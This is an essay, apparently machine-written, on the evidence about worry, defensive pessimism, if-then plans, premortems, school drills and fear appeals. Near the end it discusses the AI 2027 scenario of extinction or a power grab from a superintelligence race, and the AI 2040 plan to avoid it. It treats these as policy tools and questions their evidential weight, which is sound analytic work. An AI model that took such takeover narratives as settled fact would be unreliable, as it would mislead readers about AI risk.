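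Worrying may also have prevented some of the outcomes. Someone who is afraid of missing a deadline may work late and meet it. The worry then counts as untrue, even though it did some good. LaFreniere replied that, in other analyses, participants came to see their worries as illogical, upsetting and "for nothing". But the participants may have been wrong. To find out, researchers would need to record what people did about each worry and compare the outcomes with those of similar people who had done nothing.

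People with more untrue worries had fewer symptoms after the treatment and had improved faster. This may be because they saw the evidence against their fears, or because less had gone wrong for them that month. These participants had written down their predictions and had to check them, which may explain why the result seems to conflict with the idea that people worry more when a feared event fails to happen. Without a record, it is easier to believe that worrying prevented the event than to notice that the prediction was wrong.

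### Does worry help people solve problems?

For *Worry impairs the problem-solving process* (2020), Llera and Newman recruited 96 people who were prone to worry and 89 who were not, and asked each to describe a current problem in their life. They then randomly assigned 60 people to worry about the problem, 63 to think about it objectively and 62 to do a breathing exercise. Afterwards, everyone listed solutions and chose the best one.

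Experimenters who did not know which group people were in rated the worry group's solutions as less effective than those of the objective thinkers, whether or not the participants were normally prone to worry. Worrying also made habitual worriers less confident in their solutions. People who felt more worried at the time were less likely to say they would carry out their solution, even after the researchers accounted for how much they usually worried. The worry group was also the most anxious at the end.

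This is good evidence against the belief that worry is a form of problem-solving, because the participants who worried were chosen at random. But people who worry on instruction for a few minutes may not worry as they would at home, and an experimenter's rating of a solution to someone else's problem is only a rough guide to whether it would work. The experiment also measured what people intended to do, which they may not have done.

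Findings on whether worry makes people worse at solving interpersonal problems are less consistent. In *A Proposed Study Explores Whether Heightened Worry Actually Diminishes Interpersonal Problem-Solving Performance*, Feldman, Armstrong and colleagues (2024) suspect that the methods partly explain the contradictions. They proposed an experiment with a stronger way of making participants anxious.

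### What does worry do to attention, sleep and the body?

Worry competes with other tasks for working memory, the limited capacity to hold information in mind and use it. In *How do worry and clinical status impact working memory performance?* (2020), 138 people with different levels of anxiety did a memory task, and those who worried more performed it less efficiently. *Cognition-emotion interactions* reports that the effect depends on the task's difficulty. People with good working memory solved easy algebra problems accurately whether or not they worried, but on hard problems only those who also worried little did well. If this applies outside the laboratory, a worried director could still handle routine invoices but make a worse decision about the terminal.

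*Worry and Positive Episodes in the Daily Lives of Individuals* cites a meta-analysis of 138 results in which worry had a correlation of 0.55 with anxiety, distress and other negative feelings. Distress can also cause worry, so the correlation does not measure how much harm worry does. But people felt worse in the experiments after being told to worry, which shows that at least part of the correlation comes from worry worsening mood.

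It is also unclear how much worry causes poor sleep and how much poor sleep causes worry. According to *Examining the Contrast Avoidance Model*, between 16% and 43.6% of people with symptoms of GAD have trouble sleeping, and people with insomnia worry more before sleep than other people do. Worry can keep someone awake, but a bad night can also make the next day's problems look worse, so the two may keep each other going.

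Researchers have found signs of stress in the body too. The 2020 review describes a study in which adolescent girls, but not boys, had more of the stress hormone cortisol the morning after a day of heavy worry. It also cites evidence that people who tend to worry have faster heartbeats during sleep. Heart rate variability, the small changes in the time between beats, tends to be lower under stress. Fishback and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people with GAD had lower variability by about half a standard deviation on average. That is a moderate difference, but the two groups overlapped by more than 75%, so many patients had readings as good as those of healthy people.

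Scientists suspect that years of such stress contribute to heart disease, but these studies don't show how much worry contributes to any one person's illness. The lost sleep and attention are better reasons to avoid worry, because people notice them within a day or two.

### Can worry be useful?

Some worry seems to help, particularly worry about one danger that the person can do something about. In *When We Should Worry More*, people watched a video about melanoma, a skin cancer, and later played a game in which they spent money on replacing lost luggage. The more the video had worried them, the larger the share they spent on sun protection (a correlation of 0.42). General worry showed no such benefit and was associated with weaker intentions to protect the skin. Sloat mentions a similar finding that women who worried moderately were more likely to attend cancer screening than women who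 worried very little or a great deal.

These are correlations, so people who already cared about their health may both have worried more and taken more care. But the pattern makes sense, because worry about melanoma gives a person another reason to buy sunscreen, which is easy to get, while worry about everything gives no reason to buy anything in particular.

Worry can also motivate people to do the wrong thing. *The role of anxiety and gender in anticipation and avoidance* reports that adolescents who worried more about an event were more likely to try to avoid it, but their expectations of how bad it would be made no difference. Avoiding a dangerous event is sensible, but a student who avoids a class presentation loses the chance to find out that it would have gone well. Meynen argues that this is why people with GAD underestimate how well they would cope. They may spend all day imagining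 a trip to the supermarket but never go and discover that they can manage.

Too little anxiety can also be harmful. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* cites evidence that people with unusually low anxiety die younger on average than those with moderate anxiety, partly because they have more accidents in early adulthood. This evidence is about how easily people become anxious, not how long they worry, so it supports being alert to danger more than it supports prolonged worry.

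### If most worries are false, is worrying a waste of time?

A worry that does not come true was not necessarily pointless. Smoke alarms mostly go off because of burnt toast, but people keep them because missing a fire is much worse than a false alarm. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) argues that evolution has shaped fear, pain and other defences to tolerate false alarms for the same reason.

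Nesse's example is a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and an attack would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000. If running gives complete protection, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1%. Someone who runs at exactly that threshold is right to run, even though there will be no lion 99 times out of 100. Nesse says that 99% of responses will therefore be false alarms, which is a slight exaggeration, because people will also run from louder noises that are more likely to be lions.

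The same rule applies to everyday precautions. A precaution is worth taking if it requires less time or money than it saves on average, which is the loss it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that loss. Suppose a worry has an 8.6% chance of coming true, the average in LaFreniere and Newman's study, and a precaution takes five hours. If it would prevent a loss of 100 hours, it saves 8.6 hours on average and is worth taking, but if the loss is only 40 hours, it saves about 3.4 hours and is not. The break-even point is a loss of about 58 hours.

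Few precautions work perfectly. Nesse (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, gives a more general version of the rule, which counts only the harm that the defence removes. If the five-hour precaution works half the time, it saves an average of 4.3 hours against the 100-hour loss and is no longer worthwhile. But one precaution may protect against several losses. If the same five hours would fully protect against three separate 40-hour losses, each with an 8.6% chance, they would save about 10.3 hours on average. Robust strategies are attractive for a similar reason.

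Applying the rule requires a realistic estimate of how likely the particular danger is. An average from people with GAD is only a rough substitute, because some worries are much more likely to come true than others. If the finance director overestimated the odds, she would take wasteful precautions, just as the port's board could build in stages needlessly. Nesse's argument explains why she should sometimes act on a small chance, but it isn't a reason to think the chance is large.

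It also doesn't justify worrying for its own sake. Thinking about lions all night doesn't protect anyone the way running from the noise does. Once someone has taken a precaution, further worry takes more time without reducing the risk. Suppose the director spends five hours arranging the loan, which saves her 8.6 hours on average, then worries about the customer for half an hour a night for a month, or 15 hours in total. If she values that time as highly as the rest, the precaution and the worry together lose her more than 11 hours on average.

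The smoke-detector argument is also weaker for chronic worry than for brief fear, because it depends on false alarms doing little harm. A brief alarm is worth having even if it is usually wrong. But *The evolution of personality disorders* points out that a constantly active alarm system wastes energy, interferes with everything else a person is doing and damages the body over time.

Thinking again makes sense if something has changed. If the customer opens talks with the rival harbour, the old probability is out of date and a larger precaution may now be worthwhile. When the director arranges the loan, she can choose those talks as a signpost and ask the sales team to tell her if they begin. Until then, she has no new information to think about.

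## When does imagining what could go wrong help a person?

Imagining what could go wrong helps most when it leads to a specific action the person can take. The best-tested method is an if-then plan, which makes people slightly more likely to do what they intended. Some anxious people also perform better after picturing failure, because they are used to preparing that way. Expecting the worst is less useful when the person can do nothing more. It makes the wait more unpleasant, and the evidence conflicts on whether it makes bad news easier to take.

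### Defensive pessimism

Some anxious people prepare for a task by expecting to do badly and then picturing in detail everything that might go wrong, a strategy psychologists call defensive pessimism. Norem (2008), in *Defensive Pessimism, Anxiety, and the Complexity of Evaluating Self-Regulation*, gives the example of Sarah, who is nervous about a business trip. Sarah imagines getting stuck in traffic on the way to the airport and losing the suitcase that holds her suit and her presentation, so she leaves early and packs a spare suit and a second copy of the presentation in her hand luggage. Her thoughts start like worry, but each one gives her something to do before the flight.

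Defensive pessimists usually have a good record. Researchers deliberately exclude people whose pessimism comes from frequent past failure, so the findings below don't apply to a student whose low expectations are accurate.

In *Defensive pessimism*, Norem and Cantor (1986) interfered with the strategy by telling people that they could expect to do well. Defensive pessimists did worse after this encouragement, but optimists did not.

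Spencer and Norem (1996) tested the same idea with darts. Before throwing, some people imagined possible mistakes, some imagined a flawless performance, and others imagined something relaxing, such as lying on a beach. Defensive pessimists scored highest after imagining mistakes. The optimists, who normally set high expectations and then avoided thinking about the task, did best after relaxing, and even imagining a perfect performance made them do worse. These results suggest that neither "think positive" nor "think of everything that could go wrong" is good advice for everyone.

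### Does the anxiety go away?

Picturing disaster might help defensive pessimists by relieving their anxiety before they start a task, or the anxiety might remain and make them more careful. Seery, West and colleagues (2008) tested these two explanations in *The effects of negative reflection for defensive pessimists*. They gave 58 students, 27 of them defensive pessimists, a timed word puzzle after one of three imagination exercises like those in the darts study. During the puzzle, they measured how the students' hearts and arteries responded, because these responses differ depending on whether people feel able to meet a demand.

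Defensive pessimists who had imagined failing showed the strongest signs of feeling threatened, so the exercise had not calmed them. But they were more careful. Only one in six guessed at an answer, compared with four in five of the defensive pessimists who had imagined something relaxing.

The greater care did not clearly produce better results. The defensive pessimists who had imagined failing got a higher percentage of their attempts right, but the exercises had no statistically significant effect on the total number of correct answers. The groups were also very small, with 27 defensive pessimists divided among three exercises. The students had no chance to study, so the experiment did not test the kind of preparation that helped Sarah.

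### Is defensive pessimism good for people in the long run?

Defensive pessimists typically perform about as well as optimists, but they feel more stressed. In an early study, their university grades had fallen slightly behind the optimists' by the third year, which suggested that the strategy wore them down. Norem, who worked on that study, now points out that the study did not account for how stressed the students were at the start.

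She thinks it is fairer to compare defensive pessimists with people who are equally anxious but don't use the strategy. A later study she co-wrote followed both groups, along with optimists, from their first year at university until a year after graduation. The two anxious groups began with similar self-esteem. Self-esteem rose almost to the optimists' level among the defensive pessimists and fell among the other anxious students.

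This comparison is better, but the students were not assigned their strategies. Those who could turn anxiety into plans may have had other advantages, such as better study habits or more helpful friends. Norem has also spent much of her career studying defensive pessimism, and a sceptic might interpret the same results less favourably. A 2022 survey, *Understanding the role of stress, personality and coping on learning motivation*, found anxious defensive pessimists as motivated to learn as optimists, but it compared only students who were highly satisfied with their courses.

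The strategy may work better in some situations than others. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, defensive pessimists in Singapore worried more than optimists but also took more of the precautions health authorities recommended. As with worry about melanoma, the useful precautions were known and easy to take.

### Do if-then plans work?

An if-then plan, which psychologists also call an implementation intention, links a situation to a response in the form "if X happens, I will do Y." For example, someone whose goal is to eat better might plan, "If I feel hungry in the office, I will go to the shop and buy a salad." The plan is supposed to make people notice the situation when it arises and respond without having to decide again. Signposts do a similar job for organisations.

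Researchers usually report the benefit as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, a 2006 meta-analysis by Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran, pooled 94 tests and found an effect of 0.65. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of people without one, compared with 50% if planning had no effect.

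Newer estimates are smaller. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025), in *The when and how of planning*, pooled 642 tests and found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the type of outcome. According to The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*, the overall average was 0.36, and the average for behaviour was the lowest, at 0.27. Researchers are more likely to publish successful experiments, which inflates such averages. One correction for this left the overall average at 0.35, but another reduced it to 0.15, which would mean that the average planner does better than only about 56% of people without a plan.

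Two meta-analyses from 2026 also found modest benefits from if-then plans. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) combined 42 studies of almost 13,000 children and found an effect of 0.31, although results varied a lot between studies. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (Melum and Martiny-Huenger, 2026) pooled 12 comparisons in which adults tried to eat more fruit and vegetables. People with if-then plans reported eating 0.29 more portions a day (about 23 grams) than people who were encouraged to eat well but made no such plan. All the studies relied on people's own reports of what they ate.

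Two experiments that used official records show how much the benefit of planning can vary. In a study of 287,228 registered Democrats before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary, callers asked some of them when they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout was 43.8% among people assigned to receive these calls and 42.9% among people who got no call. The callers never reached many of the people on their list, and the estimated gain among those they did reach was 4.1 percentage points. In a much smaller study at an English medical practice, 92% of women who had planned how to book a cervical screening appointment attended, compared with 69% of the others. But these women were already keen to go, and only half of those sent the study's questionnaire had returned it.

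Planning seems to help less with actions that people must keep repeating. *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions* describes an experiment with 877 members of a private gym. Some chose the days and times they would exercise over the next two weeks, while others recorded when they had exercised in the previous two. The plans did not increase visits.

Supporters could object that these were not proper if-then plans. Melum and Martiny-Huenger argue that "going for a run on Thursday at 6pm" doesn't name a situation that people will notice, and Sheeran and colleagues found larger effects for plans in the if-then form. They also found larger effects when people rehearsed their plans and badly wanted to reach the goal. But Melum and Martiny-Huenger included only strict if-then plans, and the benefit they found was still small. It may be worthwhile anyway, since a plan takes only a few minutes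 to make.

Many of these plans were about when to start and did not involve imagining anything going wrong. The plans most like Sarah's preparations are those for an obstacle, such as "if I lack time, I will buy frozen vegetables." The overall averages don't show how well such plans work on their own.

### Is it better to imagine the goal, the steps or the obstacles?

Imagining success can be less useful than imagining the work it requires. Pham and Taylor (1999) asked students to do a mental exercise for a few minutes a day before an exam. Some pictured themselves studying in ways that would earn a good grade, some pictured getting the grade, some did both, and some did neither. Picturing the studying led students to study more and get better grades, but picturing the grade brought no comparable benefit. Picturing the studying apparently helped because students planned better and felt less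 anxious.

These students became calmer, unlike the defensive pessimists in Seery and colleagues' experiment. So imagining the future can help people prepare without frightening them, at least when they already know what they need to do.

In mental contrasting, a technique developed by the psychologist Gabriele Oettingen, a person first imagines what they want and then what stands in the way. A student might picture passing an exam and then picture the friends who ring every evening. People often follow this with an if-then plan, such as "if a friend rings before nine, I will offer to ring back."

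The average benefit of mental contrasting is similar to that of if-then plans. Cross and Sheffield (2019) found an effect size of about 0.28 for health behaviour in the first few weeks. Wang, Wang and Gai (2021) found about 0.34 for mental contrasting combined with if-then plans, but that figure doesn't separate the contributions of the two techniques.

There is more doubt about how mental contrasting works. In theory, it strengthens the mental link between an obstacle and the action that would overcome it, but only in people who expect to succeed. In people who expect to fail, it should weaken that link and help them give up. FORRT's *Mental contrasting instigates goal pursuit by linking obstacles of reality*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that Milyavskaya and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce the effect in people who expect to fail. Among people with low expectations,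 mental contrasting made no significant difference compared with an irrelevant exercise (*p* = 0.339). This leaves open whether it helps people who expect to succeed, but weakens the claim that it also helps people give up hopeless plans.

People can also reverse the exercise by imagining something they fear and then the facts that make it less threatening. Brodersen and Oettingen (2017), in *Mental Contrasting of a Negative Future with a Positive Reality*, tested this with 199 people who imagined a bacterial epidemic and 206 who imagined a bad event of their own choosing. Those who imagined the feared event and then the reassuring facts were less anxious than those who imagined only the event, and less anxious than those who imagined the facts first and then the event.

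But people who thought only about the reassuring facts were less anxious too, so imagining the fear may have added nothing. None of the four groups did a neutral exercise, so it is unclear whether the contrast calmed people or the other groups frightened themselves. Using the method on a danger that deserves more attention would be unwise, since a calmer person may be less likely to act.

### Does a premortem improve a plan?

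In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and lists the reasons. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in Harvard Business Review in 2007. The port's chair, for example, might tell the directors that it is 2036 and the new terminal has been a disaster. Each director spends a few minutes writing down why. They take turns reading out their reasons, then change the plan to deal with the most serious ones. The exercise makes it easier to criticise a popular project, because the chair has asked everyone to explain a failure, so nobody has to be the first to predict one.

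Klein's article is the source of the often-quoted claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. The experiment he cited, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), does not support that claim, because it examined the number and kind of reasons people gave for imagined events, not whether the reasons were correct. People gave fuller and more concrete explanations when they treated an event as certain than when they treated it as possible. It made little difference whether the event was in the past or the future. The experiment therefore gives some support to telling a team that its plan *has* failed, but does not show that the team will find the true causes.

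Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem by asking 178 people to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic, using either a premortem or another method, such as a general critique or a list of pros and cons. The premortem reduced people's confidence in the plan more than the other methods did.

Lowering confidence is useful if people are usually overconfident about their plans, but it is an improvement only when the plan deserves less confidence. In a premortem, people list many specific ways a plan could fail and none in which it could succeed. According to support theory, that alone should make failure seem more likely, even if the plan is excellent. Klein, who invented the premortem, also helped test it.

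Researchers could run a better test by hiding ten known flaws in a plan and asking some teams to do a premortem and others to criticise the plan in the ordinary way for the same length of time. They would count the flaws each team found and the false problems it raised, and assess whether its revised plan was better. Premortems take little effort and have a plausible rationale, but the evidence for them will remain thin until someone runs such a test on a large scale.

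### Does expecting the worst soften the blow?

People often become more pessimistic as important news approaches. They may be preparing themselves for disappointment, which psychologists call bracing. They may also take their nervousness as a sign that they did badly.

Early work on defensive pessimism suggested that bracing for a bad result could protect people. In a companion paper to their experiments, Norem and Cantor (1986) reported that optimists tried to cushion themselves after a disappointing result, whereas defensive pessimists seemed to have done so beforehand by expecting little.

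Golub, Gilbert and Wilson (2009) compared the feelings of people who expected a bad result with those of people who expected a good one, before and after the result arrived. The pessimists felt worse while they waited. When the news was bad, they felt no better than those who had expected a good result.

Kate Sweeny and colleagues (2016) reached a more favourable conclusion after following 230 law graduates who were waiting for the results of the California bar exam, which they had to pass to practise law. The graduates filled in questionnaires before the exam, every two weeks during the four-month wait, and soon after the results. Their attempts to cope did little to reduce their distress during the wait, and some seemed to make it worse. But graduates who had waited anxiously and pessimistically responded more productively if they failed, and were more joyful if they passed, than those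 who had waited calmly.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because responding productively to failure is different from feeling less pain. A graduate who has spent weeks expecting to fail may be just as upset by failing as anyone else but already know when the next exam is. The law graduates also chose how to wait, so the anxious ones may have differed in other ways, such as caring more about passing. That would make good news more exciting whether or not they had braced for bad news.

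Even if bracing for failure works, four months is a long time to do it. Suppose that expecting to fail lowers the graduate's mood by one point on a ten-point scale each day of the wait, but raises it by three points each day of the week after a failure. The benefit is then 21 points if the graduate fails, or 8.4 points on average if the chance of failing is 40%. That justifies bracing for about the last eight days. Bracing for 120 days would lower mood by a total of 120 points, more than 14 times the average benefit. If bracing also made passing more joyful, it would be worth starting somewhat earlier, but probably not months earlier.

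### What do the useful cases have in common?

Imagining what could go wrong mostly helps when the threat is specific and the person has some control over it, a defined response and a point at which to stop. Researchers have tested the defined response most thoroughly. In many experiments, people randomly assigned to make an if-then plan were somewhat more likely to act.

Studies have only partly tested whether imagining a specific threat helps more than imagining a vague one. Plans that name a particular situation do better than vaguer plans, but they usually name a particular response too, so it is hard to separate the two effects. The melanoma study also suggests that specific worries are more useful than general ones, but it found only a correlation.

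The idea that control matters is an inference from comparing different studies. Dart players could aim more carefully and people in Singapore could take precautions against SARS, whereas the law graduates could not change an exam they had already taken. The studies also differed in many other ways, including how long they lasted and how much was at stake. Control can also be easy to overlook, since a graduate who can't change the result can still find out how to register for the next exam.

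The need for an end point is also an inference. The dart players had to stop imagining mistakes when it was time to throw, and the students in Seery and colleagues' experiment had to stop when the puzzle began. The results may therefore not apply to people who go on picturing failure all night.

Researchers could test a time limit and a defined response in the same experiment. They would ask people with a real problem to imagine what could go wrong, and randomly assign them to write an if-then plan, stop after ten minutes, do both, or do neither. A month later, the researchers would check what each person had done about the problem and how much time they had spent thinking about it. If the time limit reduced the thinking without reducing the action, that would be a good reason to recommend it to people who worry.

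## Do drills and alarming public scenarios prepare people or frighten them?

Drills and alarming public scenarios can do both. School shooting drills usually make students surer of what to do. Many students say the drills don't affect them emotionally, but others find them frightening. Alarming messages are more likely to change people's minds and behaviour if they also offer a response that works. It is unclear whether published scenarios about cyberattacks and AI disasters have improved policy or mainly made people anxious.

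### How do students react to school shooting drills?

In an active-shooter drill, students and teachers practise what to do if someone with a gun enters the school. Usually they lock the classroom door, turn off the lights and hide quietly. A few schools add fake blood or the sound of gunfire. About 95% of American public schools hold these drills, according to the National Academies' *School Active Shooter Drills* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested.

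The most worrying evidence comes from social media. ElSherief and colleagues (2021) collected more than 27 million Twitter posts and 1,400 Reddit posts connected with 114 schools in 33 states, from the 90 days before and the 90 days after a recent drill at each school. According to the National Academies, the use of words associated with stress and anxiety rose by 42% after the drills, words associated with depression by 39%, and words about death by 22%. The increases lasted the full 90 days and were largest at high schools.

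The 42% figure is the increase in words suggesting anxiety, not the share of students who became anxious. If 100 words in every 10,000 suggested anxiety before a drill, about 142 did afterwards. The researchers couldn't tell whether students, parents, teachers or activists had written the posts. They learned about the drills from people involved in a group that campaigns against gun violence, and those people's schools may have reacted unusually strongly. The posts came from a period of heightened activism after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. The researchers used statistical methods to separate the effect of the drills from other trends. But word counts are a more reliable measure of what people wrote about than of how they felt, because a calm parent who complains about a drill may well mention death and anxiety.

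Students report less distress. *Drills or Distress?* (Temple, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed young people who had just left high school, 1,465 of whom remembered having drills there. About 71% said the drills had not affected them, 18% had typically felt anxious or scared, and 11% had felt safe or relieved. Anxiety was more common among women (26%) than men (8%), and among people who had experienced six or more kinds of childhood adversity (29%) than those who had experienced none (12%).

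Participants recalled drills from months or years earlier, so people who are anxious now may remember the drills as worse than they were. But if the figures are roughly right, a drill at a school of 1,000 students would frighten about 180 of them. A head teacher who looked only at the average reaction could easily miss these students.

### Do calmer drills teach students without frightening them?

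The only study with a control group suggests that drills can prepare children without frightening them. In 2007, Zhe and Nickerson randomly assigned 74 children in grades 4 to 6 to a control group or to half an hour of training that included one drill. The children who did the drill knew more about the correct procedure and were no more anxious than the others. But the study was so small that it could reliably detect only a fairly large difference in anxiety, about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

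Schildkraut and colleagues ran much larger studies in central New York, where schools taught a standard procedure and then practised it. Afterwards, students and staff were more likely to agree with the statement "I know what to do." In one study, an ordinary drill without the training made no significant difference, so the teaching may matter more than the rehearsal.

People's behaviour improved as well as their confidence. Before the training, 28% of classrooms followed every step of a lockdown correctly. That rose to 54% after one training session and 81% by the fourth drill after the training, then stayed at about 80%. About one classroom in five was still making a mistake after four years of practice.

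However, three of the four groups of students asked about safety felt less safe at school after the drills. A drill can teach children how to lock a door while reminding them of the danger. The results on fear are inconsistent. In one study of about 10,000 students, fear fell after two drills, but students were more likely to say that they stayed at home or avoided classes because they were afraid. In another study, of about 300 students, fear did not change, but students thought they were more likely to become victims. The questionnaires were anonymous and many students completed only one, so some of these changes may reflect differences in who answered each time.

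The National Academies conclude that the evidence on how school attack drills affect students is limited and mixed. Depending on the study, between 10% and 65% of students reacted badly. The Academies recommend that states ban highly realistic simulations and any attempt to make students believe an attack is real. They also recommend that schools announce every drill beforehand. This advice rests partly on professional opinion, because researchers have hardly studied how particular features of a drill affect students. Congress did not ask the Academies' committee whether drills save lives or whether schools should stop holding them.

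The advice is still sensible, because almost all students will experience the drill and never a shooting. Temple and colleagues cite a count of 39 school shootings that caused injury or death in 2024, or about one for every 2,500 of the country's roughly 100,000 public schools. By the smoke-alarm argument, preparing for such a rare event can be worthwhile if it might save lives. But fake gunfire frightens students at every drill that uses it, and nobody has shown that it makes them better at locking a door.

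### When does fear lead to action?

Psychologists have spent decades studying a related subject, fear appeals, which are messages that describe a danger to persuade people to act on it. According to the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992, people who receive such a message judge whether the danger is serious and likely to affect them, and whether they can do anything effective about it.

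People who receive a warning first judge how serious the threat is and whether it could happen to them. If the threat seems minor or remote, they ignore the warning. If it seems real, they consider whether the recommended response would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

People who are warned of a danger try to reduce it if they believe that a precaution would work and that they can take it. If they doubt either, they try to reduce their fear instead. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026) lists some ways they do this, including avoiding the subject, playing down the danger and rejecting the message. For example, a family who learn from a leaflet that their house may flood might buy a barrier for the front door if they can afford one and think it would hold. If the leaflet shows only photographs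 of ruined houses, they might throw it away.

*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), by Witte and Allen, supported the model. It found that frightening messages changed behaviour most when they also gave people confidence in the recommended response, and produced the most defensive reactions when they did not.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. The average effect size was 0.29, meaning that a typical person who received a more frightening message responded more favourably than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 when the message told people that the recommended action would work or that they could do it, and 0.21 when it did not. Frightening messages also worked better for actions people take once, such as getting vaccinated, than for actions they must repeat, such as exercising.

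In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones. These were messages rather than drills, but the result gives schools no reason to think a more frightening drill would be more effective.

The overall average combines attitudes, intentions and behaviour, so it may overstate the effect on behaviour. Someone can approve of a vaccine but never get it. A 2024 review, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, covered 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the fear appeal made no difference.

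### Can frightening messages backfire?

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, action or audience for which fear appeals did more harm than good on average. Even messages that didn't reassure people about the recommended response had a small positive effect.

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, had already reached a more cautious conclusion. They accepted only experiments that measured behaviour and varied both the threat and people's confidence in the response. In the six that qualified, a threat changed behaviour only when confidence was high, with an effect size of 0.31. They advise campaigners to use threats only after a pilot study has shown that the campaign makes people more confident about responding.

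Part of the disagreement comes from what each team compared. A message that doesn't mention a response may still reach people who already know what to do. For example, a frightening film about crashes could persuade drivers to wear seat belts without explaining how to fasten them. Such cases would produce an average benefit in Tannenbaum and colleagues' data even if threats are useless for people who feel helpless. Their data also include an anti-smoking experiment by Wong and Cappella in which threat had no effect on people's intentions when efficacy was low (−0.01) but a large effect when it was high (0.81).

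Peters and colleagues' standard is better suited to testing the model, but six studies are very few. Critics of fear appeals renewed the argument in 2018. The two sides still disagreed about whether threats can make behaviour worse, but agreed that threats do little for people who doubt they can change, unless something else raises their confidence.

None of this research gives schools a good reason to frighten students. Health campaigns use fear because people are free to ignore the advice, but schools can simply teach students the procedure and have them practise it.

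### Did imagined cyber-catastrophes pass for evidence?

Disaster scenarios published to make governments act resemble fear appeals. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) argues that American debates about cybersecurity have followed the same pattern for thirty years. Experts describe a catastrophic attack as inevitable and assume the public will panic. They say the government will act only after the disaster, unless fear of the scenario persuades it to act sooner. Journalists then treat the scenario as evidence of the threat because serious people seem worried.

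In 1983, 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war. In the 1990s, RAND adopted the name for a method of exploring future crises. One of its studies, published in 1996, described a scenario in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on the United States and Iran's neighbours. Lawson points out that the United States is now at war with Iran, and that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. Later exercises and films about cyber-disasters had titles such as *Cyber ShockWave*, *Cybergeddon* and *American Blackout*.

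The comparison with Iran is striking, but it is one case, and the RAND scenario was not a forecast. Lawson's point about evidence is stronger. Suppose officials think a major cyberattack has a 5% chance of happening next year. An agency then rehearses for one, newspapers report that the agency is worried, and officials raise their estimate to 10%. If the agency had no new information about attackers when it wrote the scenario, officials have learned nothing that justifies the increase. Detailed stories make this mistake easier because they are believable.

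Supporters of such scenarios can reply that a warning may prevent the disaster it describes. Lawson himself mentions that Ronald Reagan saw the 1983 film before its broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had helped change his views on nuclear war. This suggests an alarming story can influence a president, though the diary entry doesn't show which policies changed or whether they made war less likely.

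The reply is also hard to test because when a disaster doesn't happen, as when a worry doesn't come true, someone may have prevented it or it may never have been likely. Researchers would need records showing which protections organizations such as electricity companies added because of the exercises, and whether those protections stopped real attacks.

Lawson doesn't object to planning for disasters, and he notes that political scientists are making war games more rigorous. But he says frightening stories often backfire. Research on fear appeals gives that claim little support, but most of it concerns personal health, and a government may respond to a frightening story differently than a smoker would.

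### What were AI 2027 and AI 2040 for?

The best-known public scenario about AI disaster is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It predicts that a race to build AI smarter than humans in every way will end in human extinction or in a few people gaining irreversible power. It was meant as a prediction as well as a story, so people can compare it with events.

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a plan for avoiding both outcomes. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. AI research becomes public, so countries can check what others are doing and dozens of companies can catch up with the leaders. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, earlier reviewed the evidence on good forecasting.

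The authors recommend the plan but don't expect governments to adopt it. The consequences they describe are meant as predictions of what would happen if governments did. They chose a scenario because they think most proposals for AI policy prove unworkable once someone tries to write a detailed, plausible account of how they would succeed. For example, a writer who has to explain how inspectors would find a secret data centre may discover that the proposal offers no way to do it.

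This is a good use of a scenario, and closer to scenario planning than a story written only to alarm people. The authors also compare their plan with four alternatives. But in the main story the plan works, although imperfectly and only just in time, so the story doesn't test the plan very hard. Policymakers would learn more from stories in which China cheats, an American president abandons the agreement, or superintelligence turns out to be much harder to build than expected, because they could then see whether the plan fails safely.

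The authors ask critics to compare the plan with other existing plans, not with a vague hope that everything will be fine without hard choices. That is fair, because any detailed plan will look worse than one whose problems nobody has written down. But it doesn't answer critics who think the danger is exaggerated. Lawson's objection would apply if readers treated the vividness of *AI 2027* as evidence that its prediction was right. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as measurements of what AI systems can do.

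The model of fear appeals suggests the two scenarios could affect readers differently. *AI 2027* describes a threat, and *AI 2040* adds a plan for responding. A minister might find the plan useful. Most readers cannot negotiate with China, so it may leave them feeling as helpless as before unless they believe that voting or writing to a politician would make a difference. This is a guess based mainly on research about health.

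It is unclear how much *AI 2027* or *AI 2040* has changed policy or made the public more anxious. The best evidence of an effect on policy would again be a draft that officials changed because of the scenario. To measure anxiety, researchers could randomly assign people to read *AI 2027*, *AI 2040* or something unrelated, and ask a month later how much they had worried and what they had done. Readership figures and mentions in politicians' speeches would not settle either question.

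### Why are AI companies rehearsing a disaster?

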